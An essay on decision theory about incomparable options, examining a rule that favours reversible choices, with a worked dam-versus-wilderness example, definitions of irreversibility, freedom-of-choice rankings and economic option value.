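# Choosing the reversible option when values give no ranking

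## Options that values do not rank, and the proposed rule

The reversibility rule is a proposal in the theory of rational choice. It applies when an agent's values rank neither of two options above the other and yet do not make them equally good. Philosophers call such options incomparable or incommensurable. They disagree about how common these options are, and some deny that there are any. Under the rule, the agent should take whichever option keeps more later choices open. The argument for it is that a person who cannot say which of two futures is better has some reason not to close either off. Critics can object that keeping options open has drawbacks, that it is difficult to say what counts as "open", and that the rule may itself supply the ranking the agent was supposed to lack.

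### The small-improvement test

A standard example comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. Perhaps, then, they are equally good. To check, make the legal career slightly better, say with a higher salary. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the improved legal career would now have to be better than the musical one, and that does not seem right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of this argument back to the 1950s. The philosopher Ruth Chang named it the small-improvement argument, and in *Hard Choices* (2017) she sets it out roughly as follows:

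1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The last line holds because equally good options can replace each other in any comparison. If A and B were equal, B could replace A in line 2, and A+ would then be better than B, contradicting line 3. A small improvement would break a real tie. For example, if two tins of beans are identical, a penny off one makes it the better buy.

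Comparisons of value always depend on the respect in which the options are compared. In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject, Chang points out that cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift and oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy, but "better" means nothing without some respect in mind. So two options can be incomparable overall even though each separate respect ranks them.

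### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Chang argues that two options can go unranked even when the chooser is not missing any information. A diner tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and judges that neither tastes better to her at that moment. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still does not taste better to her than the sorbet. She is the authority on how things taste to her now, so there is no hidden fact for her to discover. The argument works well for desserts but is weaker for careers and public projects, where nobody has that sort of authority and one option may be better without the chooser knowing it. Some philosophers hold that a ranking always exists, even when nobody can discover it.

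Others, most prominently John Broome, think the comparison is vague, much as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Elson's *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* develops this view, on which there are several complete candidate rankings and it is indeterminate which is correct. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have produced many counterexamples to a principle his argument relies on. The dispute matters less for choosing than one might expect, because on either view the agent has several acceptable ways of weighing the options and no single answer.

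Chang herself holds that the sorbet and the pie are comparable, but by a fourth relation she calls parity. The difference between two options has a size and a direction when one is better, neither when they are equal, and a size but no direction when they are on a par. She suggests that parity occurs when two things are in the same neighbourhood of value overall but very different in kind. Her best-known argument for it compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose a line of sculptors runs from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart, each slightly worse than the one before. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and a small improvement surely cannot make a sculptor incomparable with him, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. There is reason to be wary of this argument, because it resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain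 never turns a heap into a non-heap.

Parity matters to Chang because she thinks reason cannot guide a choice between options that cannot be compared at all. Options on a par still pass the small-improvement test, so the reversibility rule applies to them too. "Incomparable" therefore includes them here, although Chang reserves the word for options that stand in no relation at all.

### Resolvable and permanent incomparability

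The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes gaps in a ranking that may close from gaps that will not. He imagines a man named Ashraf who can stop one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh and kill nobody; the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may reason as far as anyone can and still rank neither above the other, though he can rank plenty of other pairs. For example, he would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria. Sen calls this "assertive" incompleteness, and a plainer name is permanent incomparability. Incompleteness is "tentative", or resolvable, when more information, or more thought about existing information, might produce a ranking, but the decision must be made first.

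Sen illustrates the resolvable kind of incomplete ranking with Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks. On his reading, one haystack was probably better but the ass could not tell which, so it should have gone to either. Telling it to investigate further would not have answered the question of what to do now.

The case for the reversibility rule depends largely on whether the gap in ranking is resolvable or permanent. If it is resolvable, an open option may later be worth using, but if it is permanent, an agent who waits will face the same unranked pair again and be worse off for the delay. Agents often do not know which kind of gap they face. Elson notes that if incomparability is vagueness, it may be unclear whether a given choice is an instance of it.

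### The valley

Suppose a regional council that cares about local livelihoods and wilderness must decide what to do with a river valley. Scored for livelihoods and wilderness in that order, building a dam gets (10, 0) and protecting the valley gets (0, 10). The council accepts that livelihoods deserve weight *w* and wilderness 1 − *w*, but its values only narrow *w* to between 0.25 and 0.75.

Build's overall score is then 10*w*, and Protect's is 10(1 − *w*). Build scores higher when *w* is above 0.5 and Protect when it is below, so neither wins on every permissible weighting. They are not tied either, because a small improvement to Build would break a tie, yet Build at (11, 0) still scores only 2.75 against Protect's 7.5 when *w* = 0.25. Its livelihood score would have to exceed 30 for Build to win across the whole range.

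The options also differ in what they leave open. Nobody can undo the dam. A later council can lift the protection, though only through a long legal process. There is a third option, Wait, which postpones the decision for a year, keeps both of the others available and costs 1 point on each scale. Waiting and then building scores (9, −1), which is one point worse than building at once on every weighting, and the same goes for waiting and then protecting. Waiting with the later choice already fixed is therefore a pure loss. It has a point only if the year might change the choice. Suppose the council will have settled on one weight by the end of the year and will act on it. The scores are then:

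| Weight on livelihood | Build now | Protect now | Wait, then act on the settled weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

### Two tests of an eligible option

Before it can break a tie, the council needs to know which options are eligible. Sen holds that an agent may choose any option to which no available alternative is preferred. Such an option is called "maximal" or "unbeaten". An unbeaten option need not be best, because a best option must be at least as good as every other. In the valley, the council prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on every permissible weighting. So an option is unbeaten if, for each alternative, it scores at least as high on some permissible weighting, which may differ from one alternative to the next.

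The philosopher Isaac Levi set a stricter test. *Choice and Foreknowledge* (1986), a chapter of his book on decisions under unresolved conflict, limits a rational agent to options that rank first on at least one permissible way of evaluating them. Levi called these options V-admissible. The version for uncertain outcomes is E-admissibility. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* defines an option as E-admissible if it maximises expected utility for some permissible pair of a probability function and a utility function.

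An unbeaten option may rely on a different weighting against each rival. An option that is best on some weighting has to match or beat all its rivals on the same one. It follows, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) points out for the case of uncertain gambles, that every option passing Levi's test also passes Sen's. With only two options the tests agree. With three they can come apart, and in the valley they do. Build and Protect pass both. Wait beats Build whenever the settled weight is below 0.45 and beats Protect whenever it is above 0.55, so neither of them beats it across the board and it is unbeaten. But on any given weighting, one of the immediate choices scores exactly one point more than Wait. It is best on none, and Levi's test excludes it. (A council that could put probabilities on what the year will show might rank Wait first outright, which is the case economists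 have studied.)

Both tests have drawn objections. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) gives an example with three actions in which Levi's test rejects what looks like the sensible choice. In the valley, the test would also reject a small dam scoring (4.9, 4.9), because it would not come first under any weight. Yet the small dam guarantees 4.9 whatever the weight, while Build and Protect can each fall to 2.5.

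In *Optimization and Beyond*, Jitendranath (2024) objects to Sen's test using Sophie's Choice, in which a Nazi guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. Neither option is better than the other, so on Sen's view Sophie has a justified choice, a conclusion Jitendranath finds unacceptable. The objection is less damaging if permissibility and difficulty are separate, as Tenenbaum (2024) holds in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*. On this view, an agent may know that either option is permissible and still find the choice agonising. The reversibility rule would not help Sophie, because both choices are equally final and both children die if she refuses to choose.

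### Three forms of the rule

In its most modest form, the rule is a tie-breaker. The council first discards every option that another beats, then compares what the remaining options leave open. Between Build and Protect, the council would choose Protect. If Wait is also eligible, it would choose Wait, which preserves both courses without any legal process. Whether the council should protect the valley or postpone the decision under this rule therefore depends on which eligibility test it uses.

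Chang's argument against Raz also challenges the tie-breaker. Raz thought that when a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose the pear. Chang replies that the want either already mattered to the comparison, in which case Raz counts it twice, or did not matter, in which case bringing it in changes the question. The same argument applies if "it keeps more options open" replaces "I want it". A defender of the rule could answer that some considerations properly count only after the others have failed to settle the choice, but would then have to explain why reversibility is one of them.

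A second form of the rule is to defer. This requires that waiting be possible, and its value depends on what the delay may bring. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* questions the point of delaying only to face the same or a worse decision with the same or worse information, and warns that the chance to act may disappear in the meantime. Elson makes a similar point about deliberation in general, which has benefits and drawbacks like any other activity. Inspecting avocados in a supermarket is worth the effort because they are often spoiled, but inspecting every banana is not, even when two bunches are incomparable. If the gap in the council's ranking is permanent and no new facts are coming, the council loses a point on each scale by deferring and still faces the same choice.

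The third form treats flexibility as a value with its own weight in every decision, even when the agent's other values rank the options. *Hard to reverse decisions destroy option value*, which discusses how social movements should choose strategies, takes this approach. It lists reversibility as one basic consideration alongside a strategy's "core expected value", which is the strategy's expected value if the movement never switches away from it. In its account, a large enough core expected value can outweigh reversibility.

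A standing weight may fail to settle the cases that prompted the rule. If Protect gets a bonus of 1 point for being reversible, it now beats Build for any *w* below 0.55, but Build still wins above that. The bonus is a small improvement, and by definition small improvements do not rank incomparable options. It would have to exceed 5 points, half the length of either scale, for Protect to win on every weighting. The tie-breaker, by contrast, settles the choice whenever the options differ in openness, however slightly.

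### What the rivals advise

The simplest alternative to the reversibility rule is to pick arbitrarily. Sen says that reasoning alone cannot guide the choice among unbeaten options, and he sees nothing to regret in that. Chang advises commitment, at least where options are on a par. By committing to some feature of an option, such as the financial security of a legal career, an agent can create a new reason to choose it, though she may also reasonably "drift" into an option without committing. Elson doubts that people have this power and sees no need to assume they do. A third alternative is to keep the status quo. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome defends something close to this view. He holds that someone who has chosen law over music should stay with law when a slightly worse musical career becomes available, unless she is ready to disown her earlier decision.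 Keeping the status quo can conflict with the reversibility rule, since an earlier council may have already approved the dam. Finally, the council could ask someone else to decide, through a referendum or an arbitrator. That helps if the other party has a ranking or a better claim to decide, but voters may be as divided between livelihood and wilderness as the council is.

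## What makes an act irreversible, and how open options are measured

To use reversibility as a tie-breaker, the council has to know which of its options rules out more. In one sense every option rules something out permanently, because time can't be recovered. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of Jones, who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working and can never have the afternoon back. Delay is irreversible in this sense too. If a government puts off an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody gets that oil when it would otherwise have arrived. If the council chooses Wait, it loses a year that it can't get back.

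Whether an act counts as irreversible depends largely on how people describe it. "Building a highway on this land in May" is irreversible, since nothing else can happen on the land that May, but "having a highway here" is reversible, since the government can remove the road later. Almost any act could also count as reversible, because people could undo its effects with unlimited time, energy and money. Pols and Romijn's *Irreversible Social Change* (2013) therefore requires a definition that counts some changes as irreversible, but not all. Spiekermann's *Irreversible Loss* (2022) also answers the objection that the notion is empty because all processes are irreversible. One of its reasons for avoiding some irreversible losses is that an uncertain agent should keep options open, which is also the reason behind the reversibility rule.

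### No way back, or no affordable way back

The strictest definition calls an act irreversible when no path leads back to the earlier state. Death and extinction fit this definition, although *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) mentions technologies whose backers hope to undo extinction. The definition also covers trivial losses. Sunstein gives the example of a wisdom tooth, whose loss is permanent but prompts no special precautions. It also excludes many serious losses, such as that of a forest, because people can reverse them if they spend enough money.

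Defining an irreversible act as one with "no path back" also requires a time limit. Buhr and colleagues quote two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In its fifth assessment report, a change is irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes much longer than the change took. In the sixth, natural recovery has to take much longer than the "time scale of interest". Suppose loggers fell a wood in a month and it grows back in eighty years. The felling is irreversible under the fifth report's definition. Under the sixth report's definition, it is irreversible for a council that plans ten years ahead but reversible for a geologist, who considers much longer periods.

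Both definitions count only natural recovery. This works for glaciers, but a council wants to know what it could do later, using diggers if necessary. If only natural recovery counted, a garden shed built in a weekend would be irreversible because it would take decades to rot.

Some changes can be undone, but only by pushing the cause back well past the point where the change began. A lake that turns murky when fertiliser runoff passes a certain level may clear only when the runoff falls far below that level. Tim Lenton, who studies climate tipping points, calls such changes irreversible even though a larger reduction would undo them. Another paper in the review by Buhr and colleagues uses "permanently irreversible" for a stronger kind of change, which suggests that "irreversible" alone no longer reliably means that a change can't be undone.

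A second way to define irreversibility is by cost. Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a matter of degree, so people should ask how much it costs to reverse an effect rather than whether they can. Economists use a narrower definition, in which an investment is irreversible if the investor cannot get the money back. Money spent on advertising is lost, money spent on office equipment is partly recoverable because the equipment sells for much less than it cost, and money in a bank account is fully recoverable. By this standard, precautions are often irreversible too. If the council spends money on surveys, fences and wardens to protect the valley, it cannot recover most of that money even if a later council lifts the protection.

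A scale of reversibility has no natural cut-off, so somebody has to choose one. To say that a long legal process makes Protect "too costly to reverse", the council has to weigh that process against what a later council would gain from the dam. This is a value judgement, though an easier one than choosing between livelihoods and wilderness.

### Reversible for whom

Costs also fall on particular people, and what one party can afford to undo another cannot. Pols and Romijn build this into their definition. A change is irreversible for a given party if three conditions hold:

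- Its effects will probably last as long as that party does, or longer.
- The party cannot undo the effects and cannot acquire the means to do so.
- The change destroys something that the party has reason to regard as irreplaceable, or creates something that it has reason to think has no functional equivalent.

Their main example is Tanzania, where the government granted foreign investors 99-year leases. Such a lease may be reversible for the country but is irreversible for the smallholders who used the land. Similarly, a government can repeal a law that an individual citizen cannot.

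On this definition, Protect is reversible for the council, which can start the legal process for lifting the protection, but it may not be reversible for everyone the council acts for. A family whose farm will fail without water from the dam cannot lift the protection, which could outlast them, and they may reasonably think that no other farm would replace theirs.

The first condition works badly for institutions. If a regional council existed for three centuries, a loss lasting two centuries would not count as irreversible for it, even though six generations of residents would never see the valley as it was. A fixed period avoids this problem, but someone has to choose its length. Buhr and colleagues found that two influential papers on climate tipping points use a "political" horizon of less than 100 years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

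### Describing and evaluating

In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible", and asks what each applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The second question matters for the reversibility rule because, if "irreversible" already means something like "permanently bad", a council that rejects the dam for being irreversible may only be repeating its concern for wilderness.

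The thermodynamic sense, as in milk mixed into coffee, is the easiest to keep free of evaluation, and Buhr and colleagues call it neutral. But it is little help in choosing, because no real process is completely reversible and every option the council has would fail the test. The medical sense is harder to separate from evaluation. A doctor who calls liver damage irreversible means that the liver will not return to health, and health is a good state, not merely an earlier one. The economic sense looks descriptive as long as it refers to money that an investor cannot recover. It becomes partly evaluative if "cannot recover" means "could recover only at too high a price".

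Buhr and colleagues conclude that irreversibility, as environmental scientists use the term, has become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and judges, as "cruel" does. They screened thousands of English-language records on changes that people cause in the environment, read 996 articles in full and found 91, published between 1997 and 2023, in which irreversibility or reversibility mattered to the argument. Only 25.3% of the 91 defined the term. The articles used it in a "relative" sense, for changes that nobody can reverse on a timescale that matters to people, and in a "categorical" sense, for final events such as extinction. The review left out research centred on human well-being and management, where the evaluative element is probably even stronger. Jodoin (2024), in *A Conceptualisation of Irreversibility for Sustainable Development*, uses the philosophy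 of science to address the problem of definition.

Sunstein's solution, in *Irreversibility* (2010) as in the earlier essay, is to distinguish two things that people who worry about irreversible harm may have in mind. One is lost flexibility, which gives an agent who expects to learn more a reason to give something up to keep a choice open. The other is the loss of something unique, such as a species or a wild river, that money or a replica cannot replace. He thinks flexibility best fits climate change and uniqueness best fits extinction. His later paper *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if what people can do "is not enough". Deciding what is enough again requires a judgement of value.

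The reversibility rule needs the first conception. Uniqueness is a poor tie-breaker because it is often what made the options incomparable. The council cannot rank Build against Protect partly because a wild valley and a hundred jobs are such different goods. If it then chooses Protect because the valley is unique, it counts the same fact twice, which was Chang's complaint against Raz's use of wants. Both sides may also have something unique at stake. Sunstein warns that precautions can destroy goods that money cannot replace, and a farming village that empties for lack of work could be such a good.

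Under the rule, a later choice counts as open if a named agent can still reach it within a stated time and for no more than a stated cost. This is close to the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston's "reversibility maxim", which Buhr and colleagues quote. The maxim says that people should not disturb an ecosystem in a way that prevents them from restoring it if they later wish to. But it applies to every disturbance, not only to choices between unranked options.

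### Comparing what two acts leave open

Once the agent, the period and the cost limit are fixed, the council still has to compare sets of later choices. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s as freedom or flexibility rankings. They often call the set of options still available at a later time a menu or opportunity set, and they ask when one menu offers more freedom than another.

The least disputed test is set inclusion. A menu that contains every option in another, plus at least one more, is at least as open. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call this condition uncontroversial, since extra options cannot reduce an agent's freedom to choose. Extra options can still make the agent worse off, which is why Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. Ryan's survey of this research, *Freedom of Opportunity* (2012), therefore separates the extent of freedom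 from its value, and only the extent is needed to break ties by reversibility.

The options on each menu in the valley depend on how the council describes them. The council must decide whether the legal process for lifting protection is an acceptable route to a dam, and whether a dam built a year late is the same option as a dam built now.

| Description | Open after Build | Open after Protect | Open after Wait |
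|---|---|---|---|
| Generous: legal process acceptable, delay ignored | dam | dam, protected valley | dam, protected valley |
| Strict: legal process too costly, delay ignored | dam | protected valley | dam, protected valley |
| Exact: legal process too costly, delay included | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (9, −1), (−1, 9) |

On the generous description, inclusion ranks Protect and Wait as equally open, and both as more open than Build. On the strict one, Wait is more open than either immediate choice, but inclusion doesn't rank Build against Protect, because each menu has an option the other lacks. Pols and Romijn describe a purer case, in which the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes and the only way to save the antelopes is to kill the tigers. A species is lost for good either way, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer one course to the other.

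If outcomes are described exactly, no two menus share an outcome, so inclusion gives no ranking. Even Wait does not count as more open than Build, because a dam built late is a different outcome from one built promptly. The same problem arose with Jones's afternoon. Inclusion is useful only if the council ignores some differences between outcomes, including what is lost by waiting, when it measures openness. It can still consider that loss when it decides which options are eligible.

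### Counting options

A simple way to compare menus that do not overlap is to count what is on them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three axioms they regard as plausible leave no alternative. Write A ≽ B when menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B, A ∼ B when they offer the same, and A ≻ B when A offers more. As Ryan states them, the axioms are:

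1. {x} ∼ {y} for any options x and y. A menu with one option offers no choice, whatever the option is.
2. {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different. Some choice is better than none.
3. If z is on neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}. Adding the same new option to both menus does not change their order.

The theorem also assumes that the ranking is transitive and that every menu offers at least as much freedom as itself. Together, its assumptions imply that A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

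The first step of the proof is to show that menus of equal size are equally free. Take {a, b} and {c, d}, where all four options are different. Axiom 1 gives {a} ∼ {c}, and adding b to both sides by axiom 3 gives {a, b} ∼ {b, c}. Axiom 1 also gives {b} ∼ {d}, and adding c gives {b, c} ∼ {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} ∼ {c, d}. The same method works for menus of any size, swapping one option at a time.

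The second step shows that a larger menu always offers more freedom. Axiom 2 gives {a, b} ≻ {a}, and axiom 3 allows the same options to be added to both sides, so removing one option from a menu always reduces the freedom it offers. If A is larger than B, removing options from A until the sizes match leaves a menu that offers the same freedom as B. A therefore offers more freedom than B.

The axioms do not assume that every pair of menus is comparable. The result depends mostly on axiom 1, under which all menus with a single option are equal. This is reasonable as a claim about the extent of freedom, because a council has no choice to make whether its only option is a dam or a protected valley. Some economists, including Sen, object that an assessment of freedom should also consider how good the options are.

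Counting options gives the same result as inclusion under the generous description of the valley. Under the strict and exact descriptions, Wait keeps two options open, while Build and Protect keep one each. The tie-breaker would then favour Wait if it is eligible. If it is not, Build and Protect also tie on openness, and the rule does not settle the choice between them.

### Ten colours of dam

Suppose the council could build the dam and decide later which of ten colours to paint it. Build would then leave ten options open, while Protect leaves at most two, even on the generous description. If we simply count options, Build is by far the more open choice. Supporters of any project could win this way by adding trivial variants to it.

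Axioms 2 and 3 both contribute to this result. Under Axiom 2, going from only a red dam to a choice of red or blue is a real gain in freedom, just like going from only a red dam to a choice between a dam and a wild valley. A menu with only a red dam offers as much freedom as one with only a protected valley. Axiom 3 implies, more strangely, that they remain equal if the council adds a blue dam to each, so {red dam, blue dam} offers exactly as much freedom as {protected valley, blue dam}.

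One repair is to count kinds of option instead of options. Ryan describes a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu, who divide each menu into the fewest possible groups whose members are all similar to one another, then compare the number of groups. If all ten dams are similar, they count as one. But two colours can each resemble a third without resembling each other. If each colour resembles only its neighbours on the paint chart, no group can hold more than two colours, and the dam still counts as at least five options. The council also has to decide which differences matter. An arch dam and an earth dam are quite different to an engineer but much the same to someone who wants to canoe down the river.

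Another repair is to measure the range of the options. Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert, whose work Ryan also surveys, treats options as points in space, and a new option adds nothing if it lies within the region that the existing ones span. Ten dams that all score (10, 0) would then offer no more freedom than one. But this method can give odd results if the council uses its two scores as coordinates. On a menu with Build at (10, 0) and Protect at (0, 10), a compromise scoring (5, 5) adds no freedom because it lies on the line between them. The small dam at (4.9, 4.9) adds some because it lies just off the line, even though it is worse than the compromise on both scales.

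Puppe and Xu count only the options that make a difference, which they call essential. One way to identify these is to take several orderings of the options and keep every option that comes first in at least one. The orderings might represent an agent's different points of view or the preferences of different people in a society. For the council, they would come from its permissible weightings, so the test is the same as Levi's. To compare two menus, Puppe and Xu combine them, find the essential options in the combined set, and count how many of those each menu contains. If every option is essential, this is the same as counting all the options in each menu.

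The method can still count dams that differ only in colour as separate options. If the council is indifferent to colour, all ten dams tie for first place whenever a dam wins, so all ten count. Puppe and Xu acknowledge this problem and suggest using only orderings without ties, but then the dams count as one only if every ordering favours the same colour.

A more serious problem is that the comparisons can run in a circle. Puppe and Xu's example, adapted to the valley, has two dams, one plan for full protection, and three plans for partial protection. When full protection is available, no partial plan is best on any ordering, so none of the three is essential. Otherwise every plan is essential. A menu of the three partial plans beats a menu of the two dams by three to two, and the two dams beat full protection alone by two to one. But full protection beats the three partial plans by one to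 nil, because its presence in the combined set makes all of them inessential, so no menu is the most open of the three. Puppe and Xu show that their ranking avoids such failures only in very restricted circumstances, and they take this as a sign that a measure of freedom needs more information.

On the generous and strict descriptions of the original valley, their measure gives the same results as counting, but on the exact description it does not. Building a year late is worse than building now on every weighting, so when the menus of Wait and Build are combined, only two options are essential: the prompt dam from Build and late protection from Wait. Each menu contributes one, so Wait and Build tie. Wait ties with Protect for the same reason, so it is no more open than either of them.

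### Weighting the options

The obvious way to supply more information is to give important options more weight. The weight has to reflect what an option adds to the others. If a menu contains ten dams that differ only in colour, the first counts in full and each further one counts for very little. Adding up the separate value of every option would wrongly make the ten dams worth ten times as much as one.

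As before, a dam is worth 10*w* and a protected valley 10(1 − *w*), with *w* between 0.25 and 0.75. Let each colour after the first add 0.1. Build with a choice of ten colours then has an openness of 10*w* + 0.9, which is at most 8.4. On the generous description, Protect leaves both main options open and scores 10 whatever *w* is. Protect is therefore more open on every permissible weighting, despite the duplicate colours. The council can reach this result by judging only that paint matters much less than wilderness, without ranking wilderness against livelihoods.

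On the strict description, Build without the colours scores 10*w* and Protect scores 10(1 − *w*), the same scores that gave no ranking at the start. The council cannot say which menu is more open unless it can first say whether the dam or the valley is worth more. Wait still scores higher than both, with 10. It also leads on the exact description, where its two options add up to 8 on every weighting and neither Build nor Protect exceeds 7.5.

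But the council can have only one option, so it seems odd to add up the values of them all. Economists often score a menu by its best member instead, a measure they call indirect utility. If the council is indifferent to colour, adding the same option in a second colour then leaves the score unchanged, because the best member is no better. Ryan gives a theorem by the economist David Kreps showing that a ranking of menus is of this kind exactly when it is complete and transitive and, whenever menu A is at least as good as menu B, adding B's options to A makes no difference. But the measure needs a complete ordering of the options themselves, and a council that had one could choose between the dam and the valley without asking what either leaves open.

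## When waiting pays: results from economics

A council that has no complete ordering today may expect to have one next year. If so, it can score a menu by finding the best available option under each ordering it might come to hold, then averaging those options' scores, weighted by how likely each ordering is. Economists have used this kind of calculation since 1974 to work out how much an agent should pay to keep a choice open.

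### Preserve or develop

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, brought uncertainty into the economics of preserving natural land. Claude Henry published a related argument the same year and called its conclusion the "irreversibility effect". Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the reasoning in its simplest form, with two periods. An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land. Development is permanent, but land preserved in the first period can still be developed in the second. The owner won't know what the land will be worth in the second period, developed or wild, until that period starts.

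Let 1 stand for developed land and 0 for preserved land. B₁ is the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second, which depends on an unknown fact θ. E means the expected value, the average over the possible values of θ weighted by their probabilities. The owner then has three sums to compare:

- Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
- Preserve now and choose again after learning θ: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]
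- Preserve now and fix the later choice in advance: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The second sum exceeds the third by E[max] − max E, which is the quasi-option value. This difference is never negative, because an owner who learns θ can still do what they had planned. They therefore do at least as well for every value of θ, and better whenever learning it changes their decision. An analyst who uses the third sum instead of the second undervalues preservation. Fisher remarks that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, have done this.

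The argument works even when benefits are simply amounts of money, so it does not assume that the owner dislikes risk. The older notion of "option value", which Cicchetti and Freeman proposed in 1971, does depend on risk aversion and can be negative. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1989 that quasi-option value is better understood as a value of information. It exists only if the owner preserves the land, because once the land is built on, the owner can no longer act on what they learn about θ.

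### The valley with a year to decide

Suppose the council expects its judgement to settle within the year at *w* = 0.25 or *w* = 0.75, with equal chances. Leaving out the cost of waiting for now, the scores are:

| Settled weight on livelihood | Build | Protect | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

If the council acts now, the best it can expect is 5. If it chooses after its judgement has settled, it gets 7.5 either way. The difference, 2.5, is the quasi-option value, and waiting is better if it reduces the value by less than that. Here it reduces the value by 1, which leaves Wait at 6.5, so the council should wait.

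Waiting is best only if the chance that the council will settle on 0.75 is between 20% and 80%. At 90%, building now is worth 7 and waiting is still worth only 6.5, so the council should build, even though it is uncertain and the dam is permanent. If the two possible weights were 0.55 and 0.75, building would be better under either. However much the council then learned about its values, its choice would not change, so the quasi-option value would be zero.

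In Arrow and Fisher's problem, preserving the land is the way to wait. The valley council has a separate option for waiting, but Protect can also be a way to wait if a later council can lift the protection without losing too many points. Suppose lifting it and building late loses *c* points in all. The council would do this only if it settled on 0.75, so protecting now is worth 7.5 − *c*/2. That is better than building now if *c* is below 5, and better than Wait if *c* is below 2. The length of the legal process therefore matters here through its effect on *c*, and the council can compare the options without first deciding whether protection is "really" reversible.

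Waiting is worthwhile only if the year brings news that could change the choice. A chapter on cost–benefit analysis from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, treats the chance to learn as a third requirement alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. The options must also still be available after the delay. If the money for the dam has a chance *k* of disappearing during the year, a council that settles on a weight of 0.75 may find that only late protection is left, which scores 1.5 at that weight instead of 6.5. Waiting is then worth 6.5 − 2.5*k*, which is less than acting now once *k* passes 60%. Finally, the losses from delay must be small. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the corresponding rule for firms, which is to invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information it would bring.

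Sometimes the information comes from acting. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, argue that even climate sceptics should reduce emissions, partly because reductions can produce evidence about what drives warming. Similarly, a council that wants to know whether a dam would bring jobs might learn more from building a small dam than from another year of reports.

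### Investment as an option to buy

Firms face a similar problem. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) notes that firms cannot reverse most investment spending but can often delay it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a general theory on these two facts in a 1994 book. They compared an investment opportunity to a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. Economists call such opportunities "real options".

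Their basic example, as Fisher presents it, is a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the factory costs £400,000. It would earn £100,000 this year, and from next year it would earn either £150,000 every year or £50,000 every year, with equal chances. The firm discounts the future at 25% a year.

Building now brings in £100,000 at once plus an expected £100,000 a year afterwards, which is worth £400,000 today. The total is £500,000, so the expected profit is £100,000 and the project passes a standard cost–benefit test. If the firm waits a year and earnings rise, the factory will be worth £750,000 and the firm will make £350,000 by building it. If earnings fall, the factory will be worth only £250,000 and the firm will not build. The average of £350,000 and nothing is £175,000, which is worth £140,000 today. Waiting is therefore worth £40,000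 more than building now, and this difference is the value of the option to postpone.

The two tests can differ widely. Under the standard test, a firm should build this factory at any cost below £500,000, but a firm that can wait should build at once only if the factory costs less than about £333,000.

Fisher thought that this option value and quasi-option value were the same. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, showed that his proof was flawed. In the example, a firm that waited a year but learned nothing would then build for an expected profit of £100,000, worth £80,000 today. News raises today's value of waiting from £80,000 to £140,000, so the quasi-option value is £60,000. But the delay itself costs £20,000, so the option to postpone is worth only £40,000.

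Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact rule. The firm should build now if the project's expected profit exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to build later if it learned nothing in the meantime. If the factory costs £400,000, the expected profit from building now is £100,000, the quasi-option value is £60,000 and the chance to build later is worth £80,000, so the firm should wait. If the factory cost £300,000, the expected profit would be £200,000, the quasi-option value £20,000 and the chance to build later £160,000. The firm should then build at once, because £200,000 exceeds the combined £180,000, even though the quasi-option value is positive.

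### When expecting to learn calls for less caution

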